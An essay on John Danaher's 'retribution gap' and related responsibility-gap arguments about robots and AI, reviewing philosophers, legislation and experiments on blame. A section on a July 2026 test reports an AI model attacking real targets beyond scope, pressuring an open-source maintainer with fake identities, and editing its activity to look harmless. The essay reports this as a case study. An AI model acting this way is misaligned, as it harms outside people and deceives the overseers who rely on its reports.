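# John Danaher on robots, responsibility gaps and the retribution gap

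## What is a responsibility gap, and where did the idea come from?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes an outcome for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The term dates from a 2004 article on software that learns from experience, and philosophers and lawyers have since applied it to autonomous weapons, driverless cars and medical software. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, added the idea of a retribution gap, which occurs when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

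Organisations produced similar problems long before learning machines did. Da Silva's survey of the field, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), describes a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. A related difficulty is called the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

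Da Silva finds plausible a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. This definition excludes cases like a storm that destroys a house despite all reasonable precautions. The owner may want someone to blame, but nobody in the debate thinks that anyone ought to answer for the damage. A storm is not even a minimal agent, whereas a driverless car arguably is. On Da Silva's account, gaps can also be partial. Several people may each deserve some blame, but their combined blame may still be less than seems fitting for the harm.

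### Three senses of responsibility

Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on what "responsibility" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's several meanings with a story about a drunken sea captain, who is responsible for his ship because of his post and responsible for its loss in a different sense. *Hart on Responsibility* lists Hart's four varieties: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. The philosopher Nicole Vincent extended the list to six in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010). Danaher wrote about Vincent's scheme on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in 2011, and he needed only three of the senses for his 2016 argument.

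Causal responsibility is a causal link between an agent, the agent's actions and an outcome. An agent has moral or legal responsibility when that link makes the agent a fitting subject of blame, which usually depends on whether the agent had the right mental capacities and exercised them at the time. (Moral and legal responsibility can diverge, but Danaher sets the difference aside.) Liability responsibility consists of the sanctions the agent must bear as a result. Civil law mostly makes the agent compensate the victim, while criminal law makes the agent suffer punishment and public condemnation.

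In human cases, one person tends to bear all three. Danaher's example is a drunk driver who hits and injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, pays compensation and goes to jail.

Now suppose that a driverless car hits the pedestrian. Danaher is concerned with machines that have a high degree of autonomous power, a term he takes from Thomas Hellström for the amount and range of things a machine can do without human input or control. A landmine has very little, since it can do only one thing in response to pressure. A remotely piloted drone has none, because a person steers it and answers for what it does. A driverless car has a good deal, since it brakes, turns and accelerates by itself in many surroundings. The car caused the injury, but it lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. Its designers have those capacities, but Danaher thinks they may be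 too far removed from what the car did to deserve the blame. If so, nobody is to blame for the injury. The result in civil law is a compensation gap, a harm for which no one is legally bound to pay the victim, and in criminal law it is a retribution gap.

### Control and machines that learn

The argument that makers can lose responsibility for their machines goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Its main premise is that responsibility requires control. An agent is responsible for an action only if the agent knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

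For ordinary machines, this premise divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do in normal use, and the operating manual passes control to the operator by making the machine predictable. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias observes that even a candle comes with an implicit manual. Someone who burns down the house with a candle that is working normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. An operator with less control also has less responsibility. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

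Matthias then supposes that the Mars vehicle steers itself and learns from experience. It stores video images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses them to judge new ground. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the decision that led to the fall rested on experience the machine gathered after it reached Mars. Matthias makes the same point with an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent that particular wait.

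These cases rest on an account of how programming has changed. Programmers can inspect every instruction in a conventional program, so any error is theirs, and they can find and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error and may still be learning while it is in use. Its errors are then part of how it works, and a designer who removed the possibility of error would also remove the system's ability to adapt. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program.

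Matthias thinks that closing the gap by having a person supervise the machine would often defeat the machine's purpose. One example is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the system. In other cases the machine works too fast or handles too many variables for a person to supervise it, as with the controller of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building.

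Society must therefore either give up learning machines or keep using them and accept that they will do harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias calls giving them up "not a realistic option", because simpler programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. He concludes that we must find a way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation.

The argument is strongest for particular errors and weaker for the decision to put a machine into use. A manufacturer who cannot foresee one bad wait on the 34th floor may still know how often bad waits occur. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But he concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warning. The manufacturer could then be blamed for the sale rather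 than the error, and how much of a responsibility gap remains depends largely on how far that blame extends.

### Autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used similar reasoning to argue that autonomous weapons should be prohibited in war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten onlookers, but none that could justify the act. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face the charge when a machine does it, and considers three candidates.

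The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it take on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

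The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, because armies already hold officers responsible for what other weapons do. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and answers for the deaths. Sparrow thinks the comparison holds for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He argues that punishing the officer becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

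The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can hold it responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it might satisfy a need for revenge, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering were real enough that people would feel they had wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

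He compares the weapons with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but who cannot fully answer for what they do. He expects robot weapons to stay in this in-between position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's last step is a principle from the ethics of war, that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe enemies at least that much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Prosecuting war crimes also requires identifying those responsible. A weapon is therefore impermissible if it typically leaves no one responsible for the deaths it causes, though not merely because it is sometimes involved in accidents where no one is at fault. Using such a weapon is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who takes the blame, so armies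 should not deploy it.

Sparrow does not make this claim about the weapons that existed in 2007, which he thought comparable to other long-range weapons. He also accepts that having a human approve each strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push people out of the decision. His argument depends most on the claim that a machine can "choose" in a sense that relieves its commander of responsibility without making the machine itself responsible. Sparrow admits that this sense remains somewhat mysterious. A reader who thinks an autonomous weapon is only a highly unpredictable one can still compare it to artillery and hold the commander responsible.

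### Kinds of gap

Later writers divided the problem by separating backward-looking responsibility, which is being answerable for what has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is the duty to see to what will happen. An expert group convened by the European Commission applied this division to driverless vehicles. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, describes five gaps.

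| Gap | What is missing | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and their part in it | Backward |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Backward |
| Liability | Someone whom the law can fairly compel to pay the victim | Backward |
| Obligation | A clear duty on someone to prevent harm | Forward |
| Virtue | People with the motivation and ability to take responsibility | Forward |

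Danaher was a member of the group, and his 2022 paper calls the liability gap a compensation gap. Another member, Filippo Santoni de Sio, published a list of four gaps with Giulio Mecacci in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They keep the culpability gap and split accountability into moral and public accountability. There is a gap in moral accountability when, for example, a doctor cannot explain a computer's diagnosis to a patient. There is a gap in public accountability when, for example, citizens cannot find out why their government made a decision because it relied on a private company's software. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm, which engineers or managers may neglect if they attend only to a system's technical benefits.

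These distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Da Silva, who thinks the longer lists conflate different problems, points out that software that explains its decisions could improve public accountability without reducing the culpability gap. The distinctions also reveal a disagreement about Matthias. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him as describing a gap in culpability, while Danaher thinks his main concern is who will pay. Matthias gives some support to both readings, since he says at the start that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together.

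In 2016, Danaher writes about culpability, particularly the kind that would justify punishment. This brings him closer to Sparrow than to Matthias, but he names three differences. First, he is concerned with everyday uses of robots rather than war. Second, he does not object to autonomous robots or their development as such; he claims that the punishment people want will not match what theories of punishment allow. Third, he sets out to trace the social and legal consequences of that mismatch. He does not claim that the gap urgently needs to be filled, though he takes both Matthias and Sparrow to claim this.

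## Why does Danaher think that nobody will deserve the blame?

Danaher sets out the argument of *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* in six steps. In plain words, they are:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to blame and punish that agent, or whoever answers for it. Many moral and legal philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of these harms.
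3. So people will want to punish robots, or the companies and programmers behind them.
4. But neither the robots nor the people behind them will deserve punishment.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will produce retribution gaps.

Suppose a driverless taxi kills a cyclist. Its software learned to drive from records of earlier trips, and it wrongly predicted which way she would turn. Her family want someone punished, not just made to pay compensation. Punishing the taxi would make little sense. The company tested it thoroughly, and nobody there wished cyclists any harm or ignored a warning about this kind of error. If all of that is true, nobody deserves the punishment the family want.

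Danaher accepts that driverless cars may well kill fewer people than human drivers do, but he points out that even at a low rate of harm, robots will cause more harm if they do more and more of the work. He also doubts that anyone can build a morally perfect machine, because people disagree about morality, most moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and a machine that learns rules from examples may pick up the wrong feature of those examples.

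### Why compensation is the easier problem

A court can order someone to pay for the cyclist's death without deciding that anyone deserves to suffer for it. Danaher follows the legal scholar Ryan Calo in explaining how a compensation gap could still open. A victim who sues must usually prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of the standard of care. The duty is fairly easy to establish, and English law has recognised since 1932 that a manufacturer can owe one to a consumer who did not buy the product herself. Proving that the defendant fell short of the standard is harder, because under many legal tests it depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and learning machines do things their makers did not foresee.

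Danaher thinks the law already has the tools to close this gap. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay whether or not it was at fault. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for what another does, as employers often must for their employees. A public insurance fund could also pay victims directly.

Recent legislation has gone some way in this direction. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 for products sold from December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product for which the manufacturer is strictly liable. The victim must still show that the product was defective, but courts may presume a defect where the technology makes proof too difficult, and they must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing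 in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so Calo's difficulty remains.

Strict liability doesn't help with punishment, because it drops the question of fault, and retributivists think people deserve punishment because they are at fault. Insurance has the same limit. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin proposed that everyone who uses an automated car should pay into a compulsory insurance scheme or a tax, since all users impose the same risk and whose car hits someone is only a matter of luck. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, says that many people would probably find this insufficient to fill a retribution gap.

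### Can a robot deserve punishment?

Danaher takes his standard of culpability from criminal law, under which people deserve punishment for a harm only if they intended it, were recklessly indifferent to it, or were grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough. He claims only that blaming a robot or its makers will be harder to justify as robots gain autonomous power, not that it will always be wrong.

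He doubts that robots can meet this standard, for several reasons. Some philosophers have long argued that a programmed machine cannot have mental states of its own, so talk of what a robot "wants" is only an analogy. The AI systems that engineers were building in 2016, such as chess and facial-recognition programs, extracted rules and strategies from enormous sets of data instead of copying human methods, and Danaher saw no reason why such systems would contain anything that corresponds to a belief or an intention. He adds that even a machine with a humanlike mental architecture might have no sensitivity to moral reasons.

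His last reason comes from attempts to punish corporations. These usually end in a fine or the dissolution of the company, which people tend to find unsatisfying. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

In 2021, the philosopher Christian List made a more hopeful comparison with corporations. Companies and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and List tentatively argued that an AI system capable of moral reasoning could itself bear responsibility, as a company can. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they met that condition or someone had agreed to accept liability. His proposal could give victims a defendant, but if Danaher is right about the bankers, many victims would still look for a human to blame.

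Danaher's point about AI architectures is now the most dated. Agents built on language models write out plans, give reasons for their next step and change course when something fails. At least some of the time, these plans play much the same part in producing behaviour as intentions do in people. The objection about real mental states holds up better, because a written plan is weak evidence that a machine understands or experiences anything. Researchers can now partly test whether such systems are sensitive to moral reasons.

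### Can the makers deserve it?

Danaher expects people to blame the manufacturers and programmers more often than the robot. He thinks this might be fair when the robot is simple and has only a few creators. For more sophisticated robots, he argues, like Matthias and Sparrow, that machines that learn are hard to predict. He adds that engineers increasingly build robots from existing packages of code, which makes their behaviour even harder to predict. Makers who neither intended the harm nor consciously risked it do not meet the standard for punishment.

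He adds that even where people deserve some blame, they won't deserve much. Large teams build these machines, and nobody on the team controls the final product. In the taxi case, one engineer may have chosen the training data a little carelessly, another may have set the brakes to respond a little late, and a manager may have approved the release a week too soon. Each deserves some criticism, but their combined blame may be far less than is proportionate to a death.

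The size of the team does not by itself reduce each person's blame. If ten people together push a man off a cliff, each is fully guilty of murder. In the taxi case, each person is less to blame because they knew little about the danger and had little control over it. If everyone on a large team knew that the brakes were faulty, they would all deserve plenty of blame.

Danaher does not welcome the suggestion that it is reckless to release any highly autonomous machine that could do serious harm. We do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour that they could not reasonably have expected. But the law is less settled than this implies. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a blog post about the work of the legal scholar Neha Jain, Danaher (2017) reports a disagreement over whether reckless people must have recognised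 the specific harm that occurred or only a general category that includes it. The taxi company did not foresee this collision, but it surely knew that one of its taxis would kill someone eventually. If recognising the general category is enough, its managers come closer to recklessness. They could still argue that the risk was not substantial, particularly if human drivers would have killed more people.

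### A test case from July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it asked several models to break into a simulated computer network, and some of them attacked real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A person who did the same might still be prosecuted for the attempt.

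The model clearly had something that worked like a plan. It is less clear what it thought it was doing, since it often stated that the maintainer was simulated. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still carried on attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

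Danaher could cite this experiment in his favour, because the model could state a moral reason without acting on it. But people also do things they admit are wrong, and we blame them for it. The experiment makes it harder to say that the machine had no representation of the harm, although it does not settle whether the machine could deserve to suffer for it.

The testers are easier to criticise. They deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They did not tell the models to avoid deceiving outsiders and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI had accepted these risks with earlier models and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI compared the incident with a security disclosure OpenAI made on 21 July,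 four days before the first unsanctioned action. That disclosure gave the testers some warning, which could support a charge of negligence, but it was so recent that it is a weak basis for calling anyone reckless.

Anthropic trained the model, and could reply that AISI chose the test conditions. AISI says that explicit instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. So each organisation can point to a safeguard that the other was supposed to provide. On the public evidence, several people deserve some blame but nobody clearly meets Danaher's standard for punishment, much as he predicted. The blame is not negligible, though, and another laboratory that ran the same test today would have had warning.

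### Command responsibility

Danaher considers a proposal he takes from Hellström, to close the gap by treating robot makers like military commanders. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over them, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Senior managers at a company like Google would then answer for what its robots did. Knowing this in advance would give them a reason to install safeguards such as an off switch, and would make it fairer to blame them if something went wrong.

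Danaher accepts that this might work but sees three difficulties. He illustrates the first with Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly did not know what his troops were doing. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are less strict. If applied to robot makers, a strict rule would punish some managers who do not deserve it, and a less strict rule would sometimes leave nobody to punish.

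The other difficulties he raises are more practical. Harsh rules might slow or stop the development of useful robots, including cars that would reduce road deaths. Some robots may also come from scattered networks of developers with no hierarchy, so there would be no commander to hold responsible.

The Yamashita problem is the most serious of these because it concerns what managers deserve. The potential harm to innovation is a reason not to punish them, but it does not make them innocent. The lack of a hierarchy matters for some open-source projects but hardly matters for the models in the AISI test, which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In his post on Jain, Danaher also notes that command responsibility generally requires recklessness from civilian superiors, whereas negligence can be enough for military ones. Company managers are civilians, so unless legislators lowered the standard for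 them, the doctrine would still depend on whether they were reckless.

### Machines under supervision

Nyholm thinks Danaher and others exaggerate how independently these machines act. He agrees that an automated car is a kind of agent. It pursues goals in response to its surroundings, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can stop or update it. But it cannot understand criticism and defend or change its conduct in reply.

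Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with her toys is acting on her own, even if her parents are watching. But if her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, they are doing the job together, even if she does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake, because its passenger chooses the destination and its designers decide how it drives. Nyholm then imagines an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank and lets the child carry the gun. The adult is responsible for the robbery, even though the child does most of it.

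Nyholm therefore thinks we should ask which human is most responsible. He suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. The answers can vary. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in May 2016, killing the man in the car, Tesla maintained that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Google accepted some of the responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus in February 2016. Nyholm finds both positions understandable, since Tesla expected its driver to supervise the car, while Google monitored and updated its own cars. He accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of their machines altogether.

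de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that Nyholm's questions may point to different people. One person may be able to stop the car while another updates it and a third is best placed to monitor it. The passenger who wants to reach the grocery store and the programmer who wrote the navigation software each collaborate with the car, but they do not collaborate with each other, and neither commands the other. Even if investigators identify everyone involved, they must still work out who was responsible for what, and whether many small portions of blame add up to the right total.

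Part of de Jong's reply concerns proof. If someone deserves punishment but nobody can tell who, the problem is like an unsolved murder, and better records might solve it. Her point about small portions of blame gives Danaher more support. Nyholm's example also supports Danaher's view, because the adult intends the bank robbery, whereas the taxi's passenger intends only to get home. People who supervise a machine can be answerable for what it does without being guilty of a crime.

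### If nobody deserves punishment, is anything missing?

Danaher himself raises the objection that a retributivist could accept all of this and still deny that there is a gap. Retributivism requires that wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. If nobody deserves punishment for the cyclist's death, then no guilty person has escaped punishment, and retributivism requires nothing further.

The objection also applies to blame in general. If nobody is at fault for an outcome, it is not obvious why the lack of a culprit should count as a gap rather than bad luck. The philosopher Daniel Tigard was also sceptical. He argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new kinds of machine.

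Danaher grants that the retributivist is right about desert. He answers that the gap lies between what people want and what anyone deserves, and that even a retributivist should worry about its consequences, such as moral scapegoating, where people punish someone who does not deserve it.

This concedes a great deal, because it makes a retribution gap a situation that may lead to injustice rather than an injustice in itself. Whether there is a gap also depends on how people feel. If the cyclist's family came to see her death as an accident, the gap would close, even though what anyone deserves would not have changed. A gap can arise without a robot, as when people want to punish someone for a hospital death that no doctor could have prevented. Danaher can still claim that robots will make such gaps much more common, but that claim depends on psychology as well as philosophy.

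Some critics therefore challenge the desire for retribution itself. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) argues that people should resist it, and describes two earlier replies to Danaher. Steven Kraaijeveld tries to debunk the intuitions behind retributivism. Peter Königs points out that sanctions can be justified on purely forward-looking grounds, such as preventing the next accident, and suggests that these sanctions could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Königs's reply is more direct, because if the cyclist's family would be content to see the company fined and its taxis taken off the road, Danaher's gap would close without anyone having to deserve punishment. Public anger at individual bankers after 2008 suggests that many families would want more.

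## Do people want to punish someone when a robot does harm, and what follows if they do?

Danaher offers three kinds of psychological evidence for the first step of his argument, that people who see a harm want to punish someone for it.

People readily see agents behind events, including events that no agent caused. Some psychologists attribute this to a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that responds to anything that seems to move by itself. They also use it to explain why people believe in spirits. Robots move by themselves, so people will probably see harm done by a robot as somebody's act. Danaher thinks this tendency helps his argument but is not essential to it.

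People are also keen to punish. Every human society has some practice of punishment, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Punishing activates the brain's reward circuits, which suggests it feels good. *Retributive Philanthropy* describes a newer example, people donating money to punish a wrongdoer. These donors care whether the punishment is real or only symbolic.

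Finally, people mostly punish by retributive criteria. Danaher relies on a 2008 review by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, which found that people match a punishment to the seriousness of the wrong and the offender's blameworthiness. People find retributive theories easier to understand than rival ones, and they rarely support alternatives such as restorative justice unless these keep some retributive element. Some people say they favour deterrence but in practice punish according to what the offender deserves.

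This last finding could also count against Danaher's argument. If people adjust punishment to blameworthiness, they should want less of it once they learn that nobody was to blame, so evidence of careful testing might calm the family of the cyclist whom the taxi killed. His argument requires the desire to punish to arise before people know whether anyone is guilty, and to persist after they learn that nobody is. The evidence is also mainly about human wrongdoers. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* links punitiveness to the belief that people choose their actions freely, and people may not think the same of a taxi.

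### Would people simply punish the machine?

Danaher illustrates one objection with a scene from the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. When Basil Fawlty's car breaks down, he shouts at it and thrashes it with a branch. If people treated robots the same way, they could direct their desire for retribution at the robots, and the gap would seem to close.

Some studies support the objection. In 2006, Kim and Hinds found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. But people blamed it less when it explained what it was doing, and an earlier study found that people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked. Danaher points out that neither a robot's explanations nor its appearance should affect whether it deserves blame.

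The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* supports the objection with an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven items. The researchers made sure that everyone found more, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, whereas none of them held a vending machine accountable. The stakes were very low, however, and holding a robot accountable for a miscount is very different from feeling that its punishment makes up for a death.

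Danaher replies that manufacturers have little reason to make cars or military drones look human, and these may do the most harm. More importantly, he thinks that people who felt satisfied by punishing a robot would be deceiving themselves, because the robot would not deserve it. A company could exploit this by making its robots more humanlike and less open about what they were doing, so that the public blamed the robot instead. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* gives some reason to take this risk seriously, since it found that emotional information about a humanoid robot can make people see more intention in it.

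This reply protects only part of Danaher's position, because the harm a retribution gap does depends on whether punishing a machine satisfies people. If it did, there would still be a mismatch between their desire to punish and what anyone deserves, but they would no longer be frustrated, and they would have less reason to turn on an innocent engineer or lose faith in the courts.

### Who gets the blame for a war crime?

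Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. This left 307 people, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

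The two groups did not differ significantly on how wrong the bombing was. They did differ on moral responsibility:

- **The pilot.** Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan.
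- **The general.** Participants held him more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. He still received less responsibility than a human pilot did.
- **The two together.** When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and AI versions in any of the three countries. The averages were all above the midpoint.

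Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems correct. If people agreed with the philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps, they would have given the AI and its commander very low ratings.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility, but not whether anyone should be punished. A participant could hold the general responsible and want only an explanation or a resignation. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that participants held the two teams equally responsible. In Japan, just over 40 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

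The high ratings for the AI also support the *Fawlty Towers* objection. If people are willing to blame the machine, they may have a target for retribution after all. Kneer and Christen treat these ratings as a sign that people misplace blame, and they warn that this could let humans escape it. But their participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent a human, contrary to their claim that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system.

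A single military story may also be a poor guide to civilian accidents. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

### Experiments on punishment

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each of 3,315 US residents read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. The agent was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous.

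On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish the machines averaged 1.42, compared with 2.41 for their wish to punish humans. They rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from further offences (−0.75), but they were more hopeful that it could reform (0.55).

These results support Danaher's suspicion that punishing robots would leave people dissatisfied. Participants who expected retribution or deterrence to succeed wanted more punishment, but those who believed in reform were no more inclined to punish than others were. This suggests that participants who wanted to "punish" an AI program did not only want someone to correct it, even though reform was the one aim they thought achievable. A stronger reservation is that many participants did not want to punish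 the machines at all. Participants also wanted to punish the people and companies connected with the machine, and Lima and colleagues did not test whether punishing a manufacturer would reduce the wish to punish its product.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with real money at a German university. Each of 149 people tried to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was another person for one group and an algorithm for the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

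The person whose bonus was at stake could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away. Participants set an amount for each possible outcome before they knew which had occurred. The table shows the average amounts.

| Group | Result | Used own answers | Used the substitute's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human substitute | Success | +€2.03 | +€2.09 |
| Human substitute | Failure | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
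| Algorithm | Success | +€2.38 | +€2.70 |
| Algorithm | Failure | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

Only one difference between the last two columns is statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.041). After a failure, people treated decision-makers who had relied on the algorithm more generously than those who had relied on themselves. Feier and colleagues infer that people can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. However, even decision-makers who failed received a reward on average, and the reported tests compare choices within each group, not the human group with the algorithm group.

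If the pattern is real, it fits poorly with Danaher's argument. Nobody could fine the algorithm, so people who needed someone to punish should have punished the person who chose it. Instead, they punished that person slightly less. Perhaps a lost bonus is too small a harm to make people want much retribution.

Participants did not take advantage of this leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, but the difference was not significant. Other people may be less scrupulous, since *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports experiments in which handing a task to AI led to more cheating.

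Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research on whether the public wants to punish AI and found very little of it. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims remain unsatisfied whether the law punishes the AI, a human in its place or nobody. They describe a 2004 experiment in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of money. Participants gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. People may therefore punish a machine in anger and later see no point in having done so. A questionnaire about an imaginary case could easily miss that anger.

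### Three predicted consequences

Danaher expects a retribution gap to increase moral scapegoating. People may demand punishment for engineers who took every reasonable precaution, and courts may stretch doctrines such as gross negligence to punish them. Companies may also blame their robots to protect themselves. Kneer and Christen separate honest mistakes about blame from deliberate manipulation. The distinction is useful because explaining how a machine works might correct a mistake but would do little to stop a company that benefits from the confusion.

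Danaher also predicts a loss of trust in the law. The legal scholar Paul Robinson and his colleagues argue that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about wrongdoing and punishment. They argue that when the law departs from these intuitions, people lose respect for it and may take justice into their own hands. The public could therefore think a court had failed even if it was right to acquit everyone at the taxi company. This prediction has less support than the first, because none of the experiments measured trust in courts or willingness to take revenge.

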